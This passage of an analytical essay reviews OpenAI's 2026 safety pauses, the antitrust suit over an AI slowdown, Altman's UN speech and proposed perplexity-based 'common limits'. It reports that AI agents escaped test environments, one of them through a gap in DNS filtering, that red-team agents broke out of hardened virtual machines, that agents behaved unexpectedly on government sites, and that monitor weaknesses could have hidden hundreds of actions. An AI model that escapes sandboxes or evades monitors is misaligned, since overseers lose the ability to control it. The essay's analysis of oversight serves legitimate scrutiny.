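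The company had a second reason for caution. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. That reason to slow down came from an existing rule with a defined threshold, which Altman's April sentence lacks.

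OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is plausible, because idle computers still cost money and rivals were free to continue. But OpenAI slowed down on its own and decided for itself when it was safe to go on.

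### A lawsuit over slowing down

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

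The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements. American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and rivals can reach the same opinion separately. The claim would be stronger if the companies agreed on a date to stop training, or on a limit that none of them would cross. They would need an agreement of that kind to actually slow down, so the suit could discourage the agreements that would help most.

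The US government could reduce the risk by approving a particular safety agreement in advance, or by imposing the limit itself. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the experts asked about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results safely, though it might not protect an agreement to stop training.

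### Altman at the United Nations

Five days after the subscribers sued, Altman addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do it again. He also said that being in a race was no reason to make rash decisions.

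Altman set a much higher standard than he had in April. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. He argued that companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control. Taken literally, his first statement would rule out training any advanced model, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Requiring a strong case is more realistic, but somebody would have to decide what counts as strong.

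He called for common standards for testing models, assessing their risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted incidents reported quickly, and said the standards should not protect the leading companies from new competitors. If governments agreed, this would be the collaboration with them that he had expected in April.

President Trump was unlikely to lead the way. That week he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information about AI's dangers. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

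### The second pause

Three days before Altman's speech, another OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the agent was searching for information and could not reach a search engine directly. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, the company had taken a week to discover that its models were behind an attack.

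On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for developers continued. The headline of Condon's article links the pause to other incidents, in which OpenAI agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company disclosed those incidents the same day but gave the DNS escape as its reason for pausing.

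OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. It had already penalized this kind of escape in the old run, but the penalty evidently wasn't enough. Condon quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

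Training resumed on October 1, six days after the announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut its training systems off from the internet and had set teams of AI agents to try to break out. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from virtual machines that the company had strengthened, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

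That is good evidence that the company used the pause to look for problems, but outsiders have less evidence that it found all of them. METR and Redwood Research had discovered other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that neither had verified this. If OpenAI had waited for them to confirm the fixes, its decision to resume would not have depended only on its own confidence.

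### A limit without a number

In late November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" on AI development, which he would measure partly by perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

Pachocki expected new and transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model scores 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half. He also expected the alignment of such models to become harder to check. Under his proposal, developers would not cross a common limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

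A common limit needs a common measure, and laboratories divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. In this illustrative example, two models predict the same passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to the same total:

| | Fewer tokens | More tokens |
|---|---|---|
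| Total for the passage | 91 | 91 |
| Number of tokens | 130 | 182 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If the limit were 0.6, the second model would have crossed it and the first would not, although they predict equally well. The laboratories could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. They would also have to keep the test passage secret, because a model that had trained on it would get a better score. Manheim's objection doesn't rule out the proposal, because Pachocki allowed for "other measurements" besides perplexity, but much work remains before anyone can enforce a limit.

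Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

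The two men wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than let humanity lose control of its future, and that every leading laboratory should make the same commitment. They argued that without shared rules, careful laboratories would fall behind, and cited OpenAI's September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost". In 2018 OpenAI had been willing to fall behind deliberately if a careful rival was ahead.

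The proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. These omissions partly support Stephen Downes's complaint that the proposal amounts to no limits. OpenAI could fairly reply that it can't set limits for the whole industry by itself, and that it called the proposal a starting point. But it could have announced a provisional limit for its own models while waiting for others to agree.

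Anthropic made commitments of that kind on the same day. Landymore reports that the company wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is a short time to study a powerful model, and Anthropic set the figure itself. But the figure is public, so an employee or an embedded evaluator could tell whether the company had waited that long.

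### How far OpenAI has gone

Altman's April sentence combines stopping work with involving other parties, which OpenAI has so far done only separately. The company stopped some of its work on its own in the summer and again in September, until it was satisfied with its safeguards. It also involved other parties when it supported the staff letter, spoke at the UN and proposed common limits, but none of these made it stop anything.

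The nearest match came in December, when OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic jointly consulted the US government about serious weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The companies withheld their methods, but they did not say that they would stop their research until organizations had replaced the weak encryption, so this still falls short of what Altman described.

In one respect OpenAI has gone further than he said it would. He wrote only about stopping in collaboration with others, and the company stopped without them. The pauses are better evidence of restraint than anything in the post, because OpenAI lost time while its rivals could keep working. But both pauses were short and came after its own models had escaped. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would stop for months because of a danger that had not caused an incident.

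The Charter's promise remains untested. OpenAI has not withdrawn it, but it has also not named a rival that meets the conditions, stopped competing with one or lent one its compute. A common limit could eventually serve much of the same purpose, since it would give every laboratory time for precautions without requiring any of them to stop competing. Until the laboratories agree on such a limit and someone can enforce it, the clause is OpenAI's only published promise to give up its own position for a safer competitor.
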